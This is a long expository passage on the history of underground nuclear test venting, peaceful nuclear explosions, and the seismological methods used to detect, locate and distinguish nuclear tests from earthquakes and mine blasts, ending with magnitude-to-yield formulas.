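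The United States also failed to contain some of its tests. In April 1966 the PIN STRIPE test sent a cloud of radioactive gas toward the Midwest, and the Soviet military newspaper *Red Star* denounced it. The worst failure came on December 18, 1970, when gas and particles burst out of a test named BANEBERRY and rose about 2,400 m. The cloud reached a camp of several hundred workers at the test site, who had been warned late, and instruments detected particles in Canada. The exact cause is still uncertain, but the wet clay around the device was probably too weak to support the arch of compressed rock, while a nearby fault gave the gas a way out.

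When Dobrynin raised BANEBERRY with the State Department in January 1971, an American official promptly handed him a note about Soviet ventings from the month before. By the end of that year the Americans had counted six Soviet incidents in twelve months. Holsey Handyside, a State Department official, told a British diplomat that Washington did not bring up every one, and referred to a "gentlemen's agreement" against publicizing them. The National Security Archive suggests that both sides had fallen into this habit without an explicit deal. After further large Soviet releases in the fall of 1973, State Department analysts wanted to send Moscow a strong message, but their superior would endorse only a pro forma protest.

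All these disputes were about breaches of the treaty's terms, and nobody was hiding a forbidden test. Each side could detect the other's debris in its own air samples, but both let the breaches pass because publicity was bad for their test programs. Handyside said that one aim of the protests was to get the Soviets to contain their tests better and so reduce opposition to "all nuclear testing".

American containment improved, but Soviet protests probably had little to do with it. BANEBERRY was front-page news, and the Atomic Energy Commission stopped testing for about half a year and set up a stricter panel to review each test. American underground tests released about 25.3 million curies up to and including BANEBERRY, which accounted for 6.7 million. From 1971 to 1988 they released 54,000. The Soviet government faced no comparable public pressure, and its tests kept venting. The difference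 is partly geological, because Nevada's dry, porous rock absorbs gas better than the rock at the Soviet sites.

### "Peaceful" explosions

A state could also test a nuclear device and call it engineering. The 1963 treaty makes no exception for this, since its ban covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests, according to FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. But a peaceful purpose gave a government a reason to set off nuclear devices far from its test sites, and let it explode its first one without admitting to a weapons program.

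The American effort, Project Plowshare, began in 1957. Its planners hoped to dig harbors and canals and to free natural gas from rock. They calculated that a second canal through Panama would take about 250 explosions with a total yield of 120 megatons, and would require evacuating about 16,000 square kilometers during the work and for several months afterward. The debris clause was also an obstacle to digging craters near a border. After the SCHOONER excavation test of December 1968 released radioactivity beyond the test site, the government approved no more crater tests, and it ended the program in the 1970s. The Soviet Union went much further, with 122 peaceful explosions, 117 of them outside its weapon test sites, from European Russia to Siberia and Central Asia.

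India called its first nuclear test, on May 18, 1974, a "peaceful nuclear explosion." The 1963 treaty allowed the test under any name because it was underground. An American intelligence committee had concluded in 1964 that neither geology, nor cost, nor the difficulty of taking measurements would keep a new nuclear state from testing underground. The test still surprised Washington, partly because the intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of one, according to the National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection*. Seismology could not have provided a warning, since instruments register an explosion only after it has happened.

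### France and China

France and China refused to sign the treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The American government objected to their refusal, but the Pentagon monitored the French tests in the Pacific under a secret program named NICE DOG. It wanted to follow French progress and to collect data on weapon effects that it evidently could not get from underground tests. State Department officials warned in 1972 that this amounted to taking part in atmospheric tests, which the treaty forbids, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled them.

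### Less fallout, but not fewer new weapons

The treaty greatly reduced fallout. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, atmospheric tests in Nevada released about 12 billion curies between 1951 and 1963, while all American underground tests up to and including BANEBERRY released about 0.2% of that. Testing underground therefore removed nearly all of the hazard, even when engineers were still poor at containing the explosions. The United States had already moved almost all its Nevada tests underground in 1961, so the treaty's own contribution was to end American tests in the Pacific and Soviet tests in the air.

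The 1963 treaty did not stop either superpower from developing new weapons. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official in charge of atomic energy matters, said that without the tests since 1963 the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles would have been "at best" a fraction as effective against defended targets. Walske had an interest in defending his program, but *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, also found that the test treaties, despite their benefits, had not prevented new types of warheads and bombs. The National Security Archive goes further and argues that the treaty contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine. That is plausible, because the public had objected to testing mainly because of fallout, but nobody can know how many tests there would have been without a treaty.

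The explosions did get smaller. Soviet tests released about 285 megatons in total, only about 38 of them after 1963. Some of that drop reflects the 150 kt limit of 1974. The rest hindered the designers less than it might seem, because the warheads for the missiles Walske named were small enough to test underground.

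## Detecting and locating a buried explosion

Governments could easily spot a rival's large underground tests, even from thousands of kilometers away. Small tests were harder to spot because their signals are weak, and seismologists have spent more than sixty years learning to extract more information from those signals.

### From a weak signal to an event

To seismologists, noise is everything on a record except the signal they are looking for, including waves from earthquakes that don't interest them. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the CTBTO's data center in Vienna picks signals out of the noise. A computer continuously calculates the average amplitude over a short window of perhaps a second and a much longer one of perhaps a minute, then divides the short average by the long one. While there is only noise, the ratio stays near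 1. When a P-wave arrives, the short average jumps but the long one hardly changes. If the ratio passes a set value, say 4, the computer logs a detection.

This method works without knowledge of what the signal will look like, which makes it reliable but also means that a passing truck can trigger it. Filtering the record first helps a good deal, because noise is often concentrated at certain frequencies and a signal hidden in one band may stand out in another. The best band depends on the location. At the ARCES station in Norway, strong low-frequency noise leaves only the high-frequency filters usable, while a station in Thailand has the opposite problem (Kitov, 2026, *Recovery of low-magnitude seismic events before the July 29, 2025, Kamchatka megathrust*).

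A lower trigger value catches weaker explosions, but it also lets in more noise, and analysts have to check the results. A good station already detects tens or even hundreds of signals a day, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review for the US government. The CTBTO's rules for what counts as an event were fitted to the analysts' workload in a five-year trial, so staffing as well as physics limits what the system reports.

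The next step, which seismologists call association, is to work out which detections at different stations came from the same source. The RAINIER recording in Alaska was of little use without it. Worldwide, about 21 events a day exceed magnitude 4 and about 210 exceed magnitude 3, so waves from different events often overlap. The software tests possible sources around the globe. For each one, it predicts when the waves would have reached each station and from what direction, then looks for detections that fit. The center generally allows arrival times to differ from the prediction by up to two seconds, and it requires detections from at least three stations. Analysts review the resulting list and add to it. Kitov reports that the software first identified only about 60% of the events in the final bulletin, and that analysts found some of the others by searching the records from scratch.

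### Working out where it happened

To locate an event precisely, a computer starts with a trial latitude, longitude, depth and starting time. It predicts the arrival time at each station and adjusts the four values until the predictions fit the observations as closely as possible. Three arrival times are not enough to determine four unknowns, so other measurements help. One is the delay between the arrival of the P-wave and the slower S-wave at a single station. If P-waves travel at 8 km a second and S-waves at 60% of that speed, each second of delay corresponds to 12 km between the station and the event.

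Depth is particularly hard to determine, and the Vienna center sets it to zero for many events. This is a cautious choice because it keeps those events under consideration as possible tests. An event more than 10 km down must be natural, since nobody can conduct a nuclear test that deep.

Some location errors come from misreading the arrival time of a weak wave. Others come from the Earth model used to predict arrival times, and these can be large even when the signal is clear. Calculations put the 1961 GNOME explosion at a depth of 130 km instead of about 350 m because the predictions did not account for regional differences in how fast waves cross the crust.

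A rough calculation shows why such errors can make an explosion appear so deep. Moving a source from the surface down to 130 km makes its P-waves reach distant stations some 13 to 15 seconds sooner. But an earlier explosion at the surface would produce nearly all of that change. Only the variation in that change between stations, two or three seconds, is evidence of depth, and an error of a few seconds in the predicted times can easily hide it.

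Seismologists correct these errors by calibration. When they know from other evidence exactly where and when an event took place, they can measure how far off the predictions were and adjust them for later events nearby. Richards and Zavales question how far to trust the corrections in an area where no event is known this precisely.

That difficulty is much less serious now than in the 1960s. Seismologists have used waves from many earthquakes to map how fast seismic waves travel under whole continents. According to the National Research Council, the newer models for Eurasia can locate small events to within 1,000 square kilometers or less, even far from any reference event. That is the largest area the CTBT allows for an on-site inspection, equal to a circle with a radius of about 18 km. For North Korea's six tests, the uncertainty fell from 800 square kilometers to about 100, according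 to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025).

### The shadow zone and the advantage of being close

P-waves are fairly strong out to about 1,000 km from the source, but between about 1,000 and 2,000 km they are weak or missing, because a layer of slower rock in the upper mantle spreads them out. Seismologists call this the shadow zone, and it was why the Soviets objected to the American averages for LOGAN and BLANCA. Beyond 2,000 km, the signal recovers because waves that have taken a deeper path reach the surface. From about 2,500 to 9,000 km, its strength changes little.

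During the Cold War, governments had no stations on each other's territory, but they could monitor a country as large as the Soviet Union from outside using teleseismic waves, which are those recorded beyond the shadow zone. These waves were adequate for tests near the 150 kt limit, but for the much smaller explosions that matter under a complete ban, monitors need regional stations, which are closer to the source.

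Regional stations can detect smaller events because the waves reaching them have lost less energy, especially at high frequencies. The National Research Council found that regional data improved sensitivity by up to a factor of ten in many continental areas. It put the detection limit at about 200 tonnes for global monitoring, and at about 20 tonnes for American monitoring of countries of concern from within about 1,600 km. Instruments at the test site itself could lower the limit to about 5 tonnes, but only if the host country allowed them.

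Regional waves are also harder to interpret. They travel through the crust and the top of the mantle, the most varied part of the Earth, so a model that works in one region may fail in another. Seismologists began studying them extensively only in the late 1980s.

### Adding up many instruments

A government that can't place instruments closer to a test site can use more of them together. A seismic array is a group of seismometers, spread over anything from a few hundred meters to tens of kilometers, that send their records to one center. A passing wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different time. A computer can shift the records to remove those delays, so that the signals line up, and then add them.

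Summing the traces from *n* instruments makes the signal *n* times as large. If the noise is random and unrelated from one instrument to the next, it grows only by a factor of √*n*, because peaks in one trace often meet troughs in another. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of *n*/√*n*, or √*n*.

Sixteen instruments thus give a gain of 4, which is log₁₀ 4, or 0.6 units, on the magnitude scale. For very small explosions, this means they can detect about a quarter of the yield that a single instrument could. The returns diminish quickly, since gaining another 0.6 units would take 256 instruments in total.

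The delays also show which way the wave was travelling. Analysts don't know the direction in advance, so the computer tries many sets of delays, in effect steering the array like an antenna. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna explain in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, their history of the Norwegian institution where they worked, that this is why a single array can estimate where an event took place.

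Real arrays fall short of the square-root rule for two main reasons, according to Kitov (2026) in *Seismic noise suppression*. Some of the noise consists of regular waves that cross the whole array and can add up just as the signal does. The actual delays also differ from the calculated ones, so the signals do not line up perfectly and part of the gain is lost. Designers can't avoid both problems just by changing the spacing, because instruments close together pick up similar noise, while instruments far apart record less similar signals.

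Great earthquakes raise the noise so much that for several minutes the CTBTO's network can detect almost no other events over distances of thousands of kilometers. After the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, on July 29, 2025, the Vienna bulletin listed no event below magnitude 4.5 for the first hour. Arrays are still worth having, since Kitov puts their detection threshold for the Kamchatka region at least four times lower than that of single stations in nearly the same places.

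### From the Berkner Panel to a world network

Seismologists in 1958 had almost none of this. Only a few dozen institutions worked on seismology, and they kept paper records that outsiders rarely saw. Their instruments couldn't record both strong and weak signals.

The Berkner Panel, which reported in March 1959, wanted to raise the number of seismometers at each array station from 10 to 100. By the square-root rule, this would improve the signal by about a factor of three. The panel also suggested unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake zones, and modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing stations around the world. The improvements would cost about $18 million a year, and test explosions would cost another $12 million a year for two years. American seismology had been getting about $0.7 million a year in national support. The government did provide funding on the scale the panel proposed,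 through a Pentagon research agency, and Project Vela's seismic program had spent about $450 million by 1970.

Researchers soon found that placing a seismometer in a deep borehole improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five or ten. The project also created the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, about 125 stations in more than 60 countries that all recorded continuously in the same format on photographic paper. The network's earthquake data helped establish the theory of plate tectonics.

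The first Soviet underground nuclear test, on October 11, 1961, had a magnitude of about 4.8. Six stations of the new network and one in Sweden recorded it, and analysts apparently recognized it as nuclear. But when the American government announced a Soviet underground test the following February, the press reported it as the first. Few if any of the test-ban supporters who praised the rapid detection of the February test knew about the October one, which most published lists omitted until the 1980s.

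Single stations were still not good enough for small explosions, so the agency built arrays. The largest, in Montana, had 525 sensors across 200 km, and its planners assumed that a few such arrays could monitor the whole world. Norway had favorable geology for recording Soviet tests, and in June 1968 it agreed to host another array. The United States paid for it, and the agreement allowed the data to be shared openly. The Norwegian array had 22 clusters of six short-period seismometers, which record the rapid vibrations of P-waves, in an area 110 km across. The institution NORSAR took over its operation in 1970.

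In April 1976 Carl Romney proposed cutting the array to three short-period clusters. Romney, whose earthquake estimates had caused such trouble in 1959, now directed the agency's monitoring research. After talks in Washington, NORSAR kept seven clusters. In theory, going from 132 seismometers to 42 reduces the array's sensitivity by only about 0.25 magnitude units, which helps explain why a smaller array was acceptable.

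The cut also freed equipment for an experiment that proved more important than the original design. NORSAR's staff placed six seismometers within about 2 km of each other and wrote a procedure for locating nearby events automatically. The procedure calculated an event's direction from the array's recordings and its distance from the time between the arrival of the P-wave and that of a slower wave in the crust. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the resulting locations differed from those of the whole Nordic station network by a median of 30 km, while the network's own locations were uncertain by 10 to 30 km or more. A 25-instrument version named NORESS opened in 1985 and became the model for small arrays in many other countries.

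Meanwhile, scientists from many countries were planning a shared system. Their Group of Scientific Experts began meeting in Geneva in 1976, when no treaty was close, and in 1978 proposed a network of more than fifty stations with international data centers. The stations would routinely send short descriptions of their signals, and full recordings on request. The group then ran three worldwide trials, the first in 1984. When governments negotiated the CTBT in the 1990s, they had a design that scientists had already tried out.

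The seismic part of today's International Monitoring System will have 170 stations when complete, as many as the Geneva network, which was never built. Detection depends on the 50 primary stations, which send data to Vienna continuously. The 120 auxiliary stations send data on request, to improve estimates of an event's location and size. Thirty-four arrays are in operation. NORSAR's large array became the system's first certified station in 2000, and by February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) had certified 307 of 337 facilities, including laboratories and the stations that monitor sound and radioactivity.

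### What a detection threshold means

The CTBTO says its monitoring system can currently detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield. The National Research Council estimated lower detection limits for much of the world, based on the 38 primary stations sending data in late 2007.

| Area | Magnitude detected with 90% probability | Yield where waves travel well | Yield where waves travel poorly |
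|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 3.8 | 220 tonnes | 560 tonnes |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 3.4 | 90 tonnes | 220 tonnes |

Seismic waves travel well under North Korea, most of Russia and large parts of China, and poorly under Iran and much of Turkey. The CTBTO's figure is close to the least favorable one in the table, so it is probably a cautious figure for the whole world. The system does better around former test sites, where planners put more coverage.

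The 90% refers to the chance that at least three stations detect the event, which is enough to estimate its location. Suppose five stations are well placed to record an explosion, and each has an 80% chance of detecting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least three detect it is 94%. If the explosion is weaker and each station has a 50% chance, the chance that at least three detect it is also 50%. If each station has a 20% chance, it falls to 6%.

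Detection is therefore less likely below the threshold but still possible, and an explosion just above it can still escape detection. In April 2026 the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told reporters that his organization was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to the news outlet Rudaw. A government thinking of cheating has to consider the chance of being caught over a whole series of tests. If each of five tests had a 30% chance of being detected, the network would have an 83% chance of detecting at least one. This assumes that the chances are independent, which favors the monitor, because tests of the same size at the same place might all be missed for the same reason.

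### Matching new signals to old ones

The standard detector does not use the shape of a signal, which carries a lot of information. Two events at nearly the same place send their waves along nearly the same path, so they leave traces of similar shape at a given station even if one event is much smaller. Seismologists can use the recording of a known event as a template. A computer slides the template along a new recording and at each point calculates a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the two shapes match exactly, whatever their size, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

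Kitov estimates that this method increases sensitivity by a factor of two to ten, depending on the noise, so the tenfold gain researchers often cite is better treated as the upper end. There is good evidence that the method finds real events. Kitov reports that in trials at the Vienna center, analysts who reviewed its results under their normal rules ended up with 50% to 100% more events than the official bulletin. A later run, covering three days around China's alleged 2020 test, produced 30 events in the region, compared with one in the bulletin, but no analyst had checked them.

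The main weakness is that the method needs an earlier recording of an event from nearly the same place. For stations at regional distances, the old and new events can be no more than several kilometers apart, though at long range tens of kilometers may be close enough. The method therefore suits an established test site or an active earthquake zone, and helps much less with detecting a first test somewhere new. Noise that resembles the template is another problem. Kitov has found that adding computer-generated random noise can break up the resemblance, and reports that doing so halved the detection threshold in the Kamchatka study.

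An overlapping earthquake can also defeat the method. Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos took recordings of explosions in Nevada, scaled them down to imitate smaller explosions and inserted them into recordings of earthquakes. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) reports that their detector normally found a 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time, but only 37% of the time when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 km of the explosion. A tester could not schedule such an earthquake, but might keep a device ready and wait for one. Carmichael still thinks an earthquake is unlikely to hide an explosion completely, because monitors also look for other evidence, such as radioactive material in the air.

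## Telling explosions from earthquakes

Once analysts have located an event, they have to work out what caused it. Earthquakes are far too common to study each one by hand, so seismologists look for discriminants, which are measurements that distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

### What the source does to the waves

Because an explosion pushes outward evenly, all its P-waves begin with a push. When a fault slips, each side squeezes the rock ahead of it and stretches the rock behind it, so the P-waves spread out in four lobes, two beginning with a push and two with a pull. The Office of Technology Assessment puts an earthquake's P-waves at about 20% of the level of its S-waves. A perfectly round explosion in uniform rock would make no S-waves.

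A ruptured fault is also usually much larger than the cavity of an explosion with equally strong P-waves, and a larger source sends out longer waves. Earthquakes therefore tend to make stronger low-frequency surface waves.

Real explosions follow this theory only roughly. In 1962 Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who specialized in quarry blasts, pointed out that distant records of underground tests often showed a strong P-wave and no S-wave, a pattern he called the "lonesome P". But many other tests produced S-waves, some of them strong. Part of a P-wave turns into an S-wave when it strikes the Earth's surface or a boundary between rock layers, and an explosion can also release strain already stored in the rock. After this disappointment, seismologists gave little weight to a discriminant based only on theory until it had passed stringent tests on real explosions and earthquakes.

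### Why first motion failed

The experts at Geneva in 1958 had relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. But the start of a P-wave is usually its weakest part, and on a real record the wave often emerges gradually from the background noise. By the time an analyst can see it clearly, the trace may already have gone up and down several times. Accepting only signals well above the noise made the readings more reliable, but it ruled out most small events.

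A definite downward first motion at one station shows that the event was not a simple explosion. But even clear upward readings at every station don't prove that it was one, because an earthquake's first motion may have been downward only where there were no instruments.

This problem is especially bad for thrust earthquakes, in which one block of rock rides up over another. The P-waves that reach distant stations leave the source steeply downward, and for many thrust faults that direction lies inside a lobe where the first motion is a push. Ogden, Selby and colleagues at Blacknest, the British government's center for seismic monitoring of nuclear tests, warn in *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (2025) that shallow thrust earthquakes can resemble explosions in several other ways.

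### Clearing events by place and depth

Analysts can identify most earthquakes without looking closely at the shape of the waves. About 70% of earthquakes occur under the ocean, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). A nuclear explosion in the water would be extremely loud underwater, and drilling a deep enough hole in the seabed is impractical in most places. If underwater microphones pick up nothing, an event at sea was almost certainly an earthquake. This greatly helped in monitoring the Soviet Union, which had about 550 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year. Two-thirds of them were in oceanic areas, mostly off the Pacific coast, which left about 180 on land.

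Analysts can rule out many of the other events because they are too deep to be explosions. Arrival times alone often give a poor estimate of depth, but analysts can sometimes use an echo. Some of the P-wave energy travels upward from the source, bounces off the Earth's surface and follows the direct wave down. If P-waves travel at 6 km a second, the echo from an earthquake 20 km deep arrives six or seven seconds after the direct wave. The echo from a bomb 600 m down arrives within a few tenths of a second and merges with the direct wave. In principle this works for events of any size, though the echoes of small events are often too faint to pick out.

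In a 1983 study cited by Richards and Zavales, Lynn Sykes and colleagues found that 90% of events of mb 4.5 and above could be identified as earthquakes because they were more than 30 km deep, more than 25 km out at sea, or both. An explosion of about 1 kt at the main Soviet test site, or about 5 kt in Nevada, registers at about mb 4.5. About 2,700 earthquakes of at least that magnitude occur each year, so depth and location would leave roughly 270 unidentified. Sykes and colleagues found that comparing surface waves with P-waves could identify all of these.

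### Comparing Ms with mb

The P-waves used for mb vibrate about once a second, and the surface waves used for Ms about once every 20 seconds. Earthquakes put more of their energy into these surface waves than explosions do, so an earthquake should have a higher Ms than an explosion with the same mb.

James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions in the California–Nevada region. Among events with short-period waves of the same size, most earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion. They published the results on June 1, 1963, six weeks before the test-ban negotiators met in Moscow.

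The underground test LONGSHOT, in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, had an Ms of only 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would be expected to have an Ms of about 6.1. The difference of 2.2 units means the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times smaller. Robert Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy then applied this comparison of Ms and mb to two events in southern Algeria and correctly identified them as nuclear explosions.

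LONGSHOT was an unusually easy case. In a larger comparison of Nevada explosions with Nevada earthquakes, completed in 1971, the average gap was 0.8 units, which makes the earthquakes' surface waves a little over six times as large. The relation between Ms and mb varies by region, so analysts get the best results when they have a plot of past events from the same area. Even then, the method can't identify some Nevada explosions because they fall between the two groups.

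How well the groups separate depends on both the average gap between them and the scatter of individual events. If both groups scatter around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 units, a line halfway across a gap of 0.8 units would put about 9% of each group on the wrong side. Reducing the scatter to 0.2 units would cut this to about 2%. Seismologists therefore had good reason to spend years refining how they measured the two magnitudes.

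Richards and Zavales judge that the method would have been good enough to monitor compliance with the magnitude limit proposed in 1960, though the worldwide network would have needed strengthening to detect more events in Eurasia.

### Smaller events and regional waves

Explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with the same body-wave magnitude (mb), but analysts have to measure those waves to make the comparison. Below about magnitude 4, surface waves are usually too small for distant stations to detect. A small earthquake may still produce a measurable surface wave when an explosion with the same mb does not, so the comparison is better at identifying small earthquakes than small explosions. A missing surface wave is useful evidence of an explosion only if analysts are confident that they would have detected one from an earthquake.

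In routine use, the comparison rules out far fewer events as possible explosions than the 1983 result might suggest. Ogden and colleagues cite a figure of about 40% for screening at the CTBTO's data center. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Sykes and colleagues asked what seismologists could identify above mb 4.5, while a routine screen must also handle smaller events and should almost never dismiss an explosion.

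In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that all the methods together, with stations outside the Soviet Union, would fail to identify about 18 of the roughly 180 land earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 and above. Any one event had only about a one-in-ten chance of remaining unidentified, so a government could not count on hiding a secret test. But 18 earthquakes a year would still have raised questions, many more than the two or three inspections Khrushchev had offered could have resolved.

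Regional stations made it possible to identify smaller events by comparing their P-waves and S-waves directly. Analysts filter the record to a band of high frequencies, typically several vibrations a second or more, and divide the P-wave amplitude in that band by the S-wave amplitude. This largely removes the effect of the event's size, and a high ratio points to an explosion. The idea is close to Leet's lonesome P, but it became a useful method only in the 1990s, after careful quantitative work. Analysts have to correct for the path because P-waves and S-waves lose energy at different rates as they cross the crust. The best choice of waves and frequencies also varies by region.

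Early trials with high frequencies produced some discouraging results for small Nevada tests and earthquakes in the western United States. Some experts blamed the local rock or the instruments, while others suspected a basic limit of seismology. In 1988 they agreed that a network inside the Soviet Union would identify events down to magnitude 3.5, but disagreed about whether it could reach 3.0. By 2002, according to the National Academy of Sciences, seismologists had separated explosions from earthquakes in many regions down to magnitude 3, which corresponds to a yield of only about 30 tonnes in hard rock. The experts who thought magnitude 3.0 was achievable had therefore been largely right.

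Telling explosions from earthquakes requires good recordings of the event, and recordings of earlier explosions and earthquakes from the region for comparison. When an event of about magnitude 2.5 occurred near the Novaya Zemlya test site on December 31, 1992, seismologists needed several months of work to establish that it was a very small earthquake.

### An earthquake beside a test site

Analysts are most confident when several kinds of evidence agree, as they did for an mb 4.8 event near Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, on February 27, 2022. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, located it together with past tests whose positions were well known, and placed it about 25 km northwest of the test tunnels. At regional stations, its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the area than those of past nuclear tests. Slip on a reverse fault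 at a depth of 20 to 25 km best matched the recordings. Echoes recorded in Alaska supported that depth, which is too deep for a nuclear test.

An event this large produces usable signals at many stations. The alleged Chinese test of June 2020 had a magnitude of only 2.75, so its waves were about a hundred times smaller. A NORSAR seismologist told NPR in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the ratios of its waves fit an explosion, but he did not consider this conclusive because the signal was weak and came from a single station.

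### The "99%" method

The Lop Nor study described the motion at the source with a moment tensor, a symmetric three-by-three table with six independent numbers. For an ideal explosion, the three numbers on the diagonal are equal and positive and the rest are zero. For pure slip on a fault, the diagonal numbers add to zero because the rock changes shape without changing volume. To find the tensor, a computer calculates the seismograms that each of the six numbers would produce alone, then finds the combination that best fits the recordings.

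Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge's *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere* (2024) uses these tensors to classify events statistically. The researchers, from the Australian National University and Los Alamos, scaled the six numbers to remove the size of the event, which made each event a point on a sphere in six-dimensional space. Explosions tend to cluster in one area of the sphere and earthquakes in another. The researchers found that these clusters are stretched in some directions, so they fitted an elongated distribution to each, whereas earlier methods had treated the clusters as round. They then used Bayes's rule to calculate which cluster a new event more probably belongs to.

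In a test on 140 known explosions and 1,149 earthquakes from the western United States, the method correctly classified 99% of the explosions and 98% of the earthquakes. It misclassified two explosions, a 1983 nuclear test named CROWDIE and a 2018 chemical explosion in a deep borehole. It also identified all six North Korean tests. According to the science magazine Eos, earlier models had misclassified some of the 2016 and 2017 tests.

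The result improves on the previous success rate for the 140 explosions, which was 82%. But EarthSky's *Underground nuclear tests now 99% detectable* (2024), which reprinted a press release under that headline, wrongly suggests that the figure is a detection rate. Instruments had already detected every event used to test the method, and had recorded each one well enough for someone to calculate a moment tensor. That is often impossible for the small explosions that worry monitors most.

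Earthquakes are also so common that even a 2% error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a region has 1,000 earthquakes and one secret nuclear test, all with usable moment tensors. At the published error rates, the method would almost certainly flag the test, but it would also flag about 20 earthquakes. A flagged event would therefore have only about a 5% chance of being the test. This makes the method much more useful for ruling out earthquakes than for showing that a government conducted a test, and its developers present it as a screening tool to use alongside others.

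Moment tensors can be wrong, as Hoggard acknowledges. Ogden and colleagues showed how wrong they can be, using a North Korean event that seismologists believe was a collapse following the 2017 nuclear test. With the settings that fit the recordings best, the tensor showed rock closing inward, as expected for a collapse. When they used the timing corrections from the nuclear test, which differed by about four seconds, the event looked mostly like slip on a fault, although the fit was poor. When they kept the better timing but used a higher-frequency filter, it looked like an explosion. They described that fit as "not unreasonable", so an analyst who tried only that filter might not have noticed the mistake.

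Part of the difficulty is that nuclear tests are always less than about 5 km deep, and surface waves from sources that shallow carry almost no information about some of the tensor's six numbers. The NORSAR seismologist Alvizuri (2025) proposes calculating the probability of each type of source instead of reporting a single best fit. This would show when the same recordings are compatible with both an explosion and an earthquake, though it would not improve the data.

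### What machine learning picks up

Researchers also train machine-learning models to classify events from seismic recordings. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) compared several models on earthquakes, explosions and surface events such as landslides in the Pacific Northwest. Deep-learning models, which learn useful patterns from the data, did better than models using measurements chosen in advance. An analysis of the deep-learning models showed that they identified earthquakes mostly from energy at 5 to 15 vibrations a second around the arrival of the S-wave. They identified explosions from energy at 1 to 5 vibrations a second, at the start of the P-wave and in the long tail of the signal.

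No state has tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific Northwest, so the explosions in these records are chemical, and many chemical blasts produce less high-frequency energy than a small nuclear test would. A model trained on them could learn to recognize local blasting and still miss a nuclear test. The researchers found that adding recordings from other regions helped their models work in more places. This remedy is limited for nuclear monitoring because recordings of nuclear explosions exist for only a few places.

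### Mine blasts and rare events

Mining companies set off far more explosions than weapons laboratories ever did. The National Academy of Sciences estimates that a few hundred chemical explosions a year reach magnitude 3, and that nearby stations can detect many thousands of smaller ones. In the 1980s, about 20 US mines each fired blasts of around 200 tonnes tens of times a year.

To break up a large volume of rock, miners usually fire a hundred or more small charges a few meters apart, with short delays between them, because one big charge works poorly. This "ripple firing" spreads the source out in space and time, which makes a blast look more like a small earthquake on some measures. It can also leave a recognizable pattern at high frequencies. Charges fired every 25 milliseconds, for example, produce waves that reinforce each other at 40 vibrations a second. A station has to be fairly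 close to record such frequencies, though. A large enough blast might also hide the signal of a nuclear test below 1 kt.

Mines also produce rockbursts, in which the rock around a tunnel suddenly breaks into the open space. Their waves resemble those of small earthquakes, but they are too shallow for analysts to rule out an explosion by depth. Whole sections of a mine can also collapse, as happened in the Urals and in Wyoming in 1995. Both collapses needed special study, as did one or two events a year in the early years of the international network. Such events are hard to classify partly because they are rare, so analysts have few earlier examples to compare them with.

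A large chemical charge fired all at once is even harder to identify. A shallow one will probably leave a crater that satellites can see, but if the charge is buried deep enough to leave the surface intact, seismologists cannot tell it from a small nuclear test.

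## Measuring yield and the dispute over Soviet compliance

The dispute over the 150 kt limit was about how large the Soviet tests were. Seismologists had to estimate yields from magnitudes, and for years the American government used a method that made Soviet tests look much larger than they were.

### From magnitude to yield

To calculate a body-wave magnitude (mb), an analyst measures the largest swing in the first few seconds of the P-wave, divides it by the duration of one cycle of the wave, takes the logarithm and adds a correction for distance. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the standard deviation between stations' readings of the same event is typically 0.3 to 0.4 units, or 0.1 to 0.15 once analysts correct for the known peculiarities of each station. Averaging many stations reduces the error, but the average comes out too high if analysts ignore the stations where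 the wave was too weak to record, as they did with RAINIER. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) avoided this mistake in their study of Soviet tests by using a statistical method that accounts for each station's detection threshold.

Seismologists then relate magnitude to yield with a straight line:

mb = *a* + *b* log *Y*

*Y* is the yield in kilotons. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion, and *b* is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists find both by fitting the line to past explosions of known yield. When the 150 kt limit took effect, American analysts had such data only from their own tests and some French tests in the Sahara.

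Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote these formulas from earlier studies of the two main test sites:

- Nevada, in wet rock below the water table: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Balapan, part of the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

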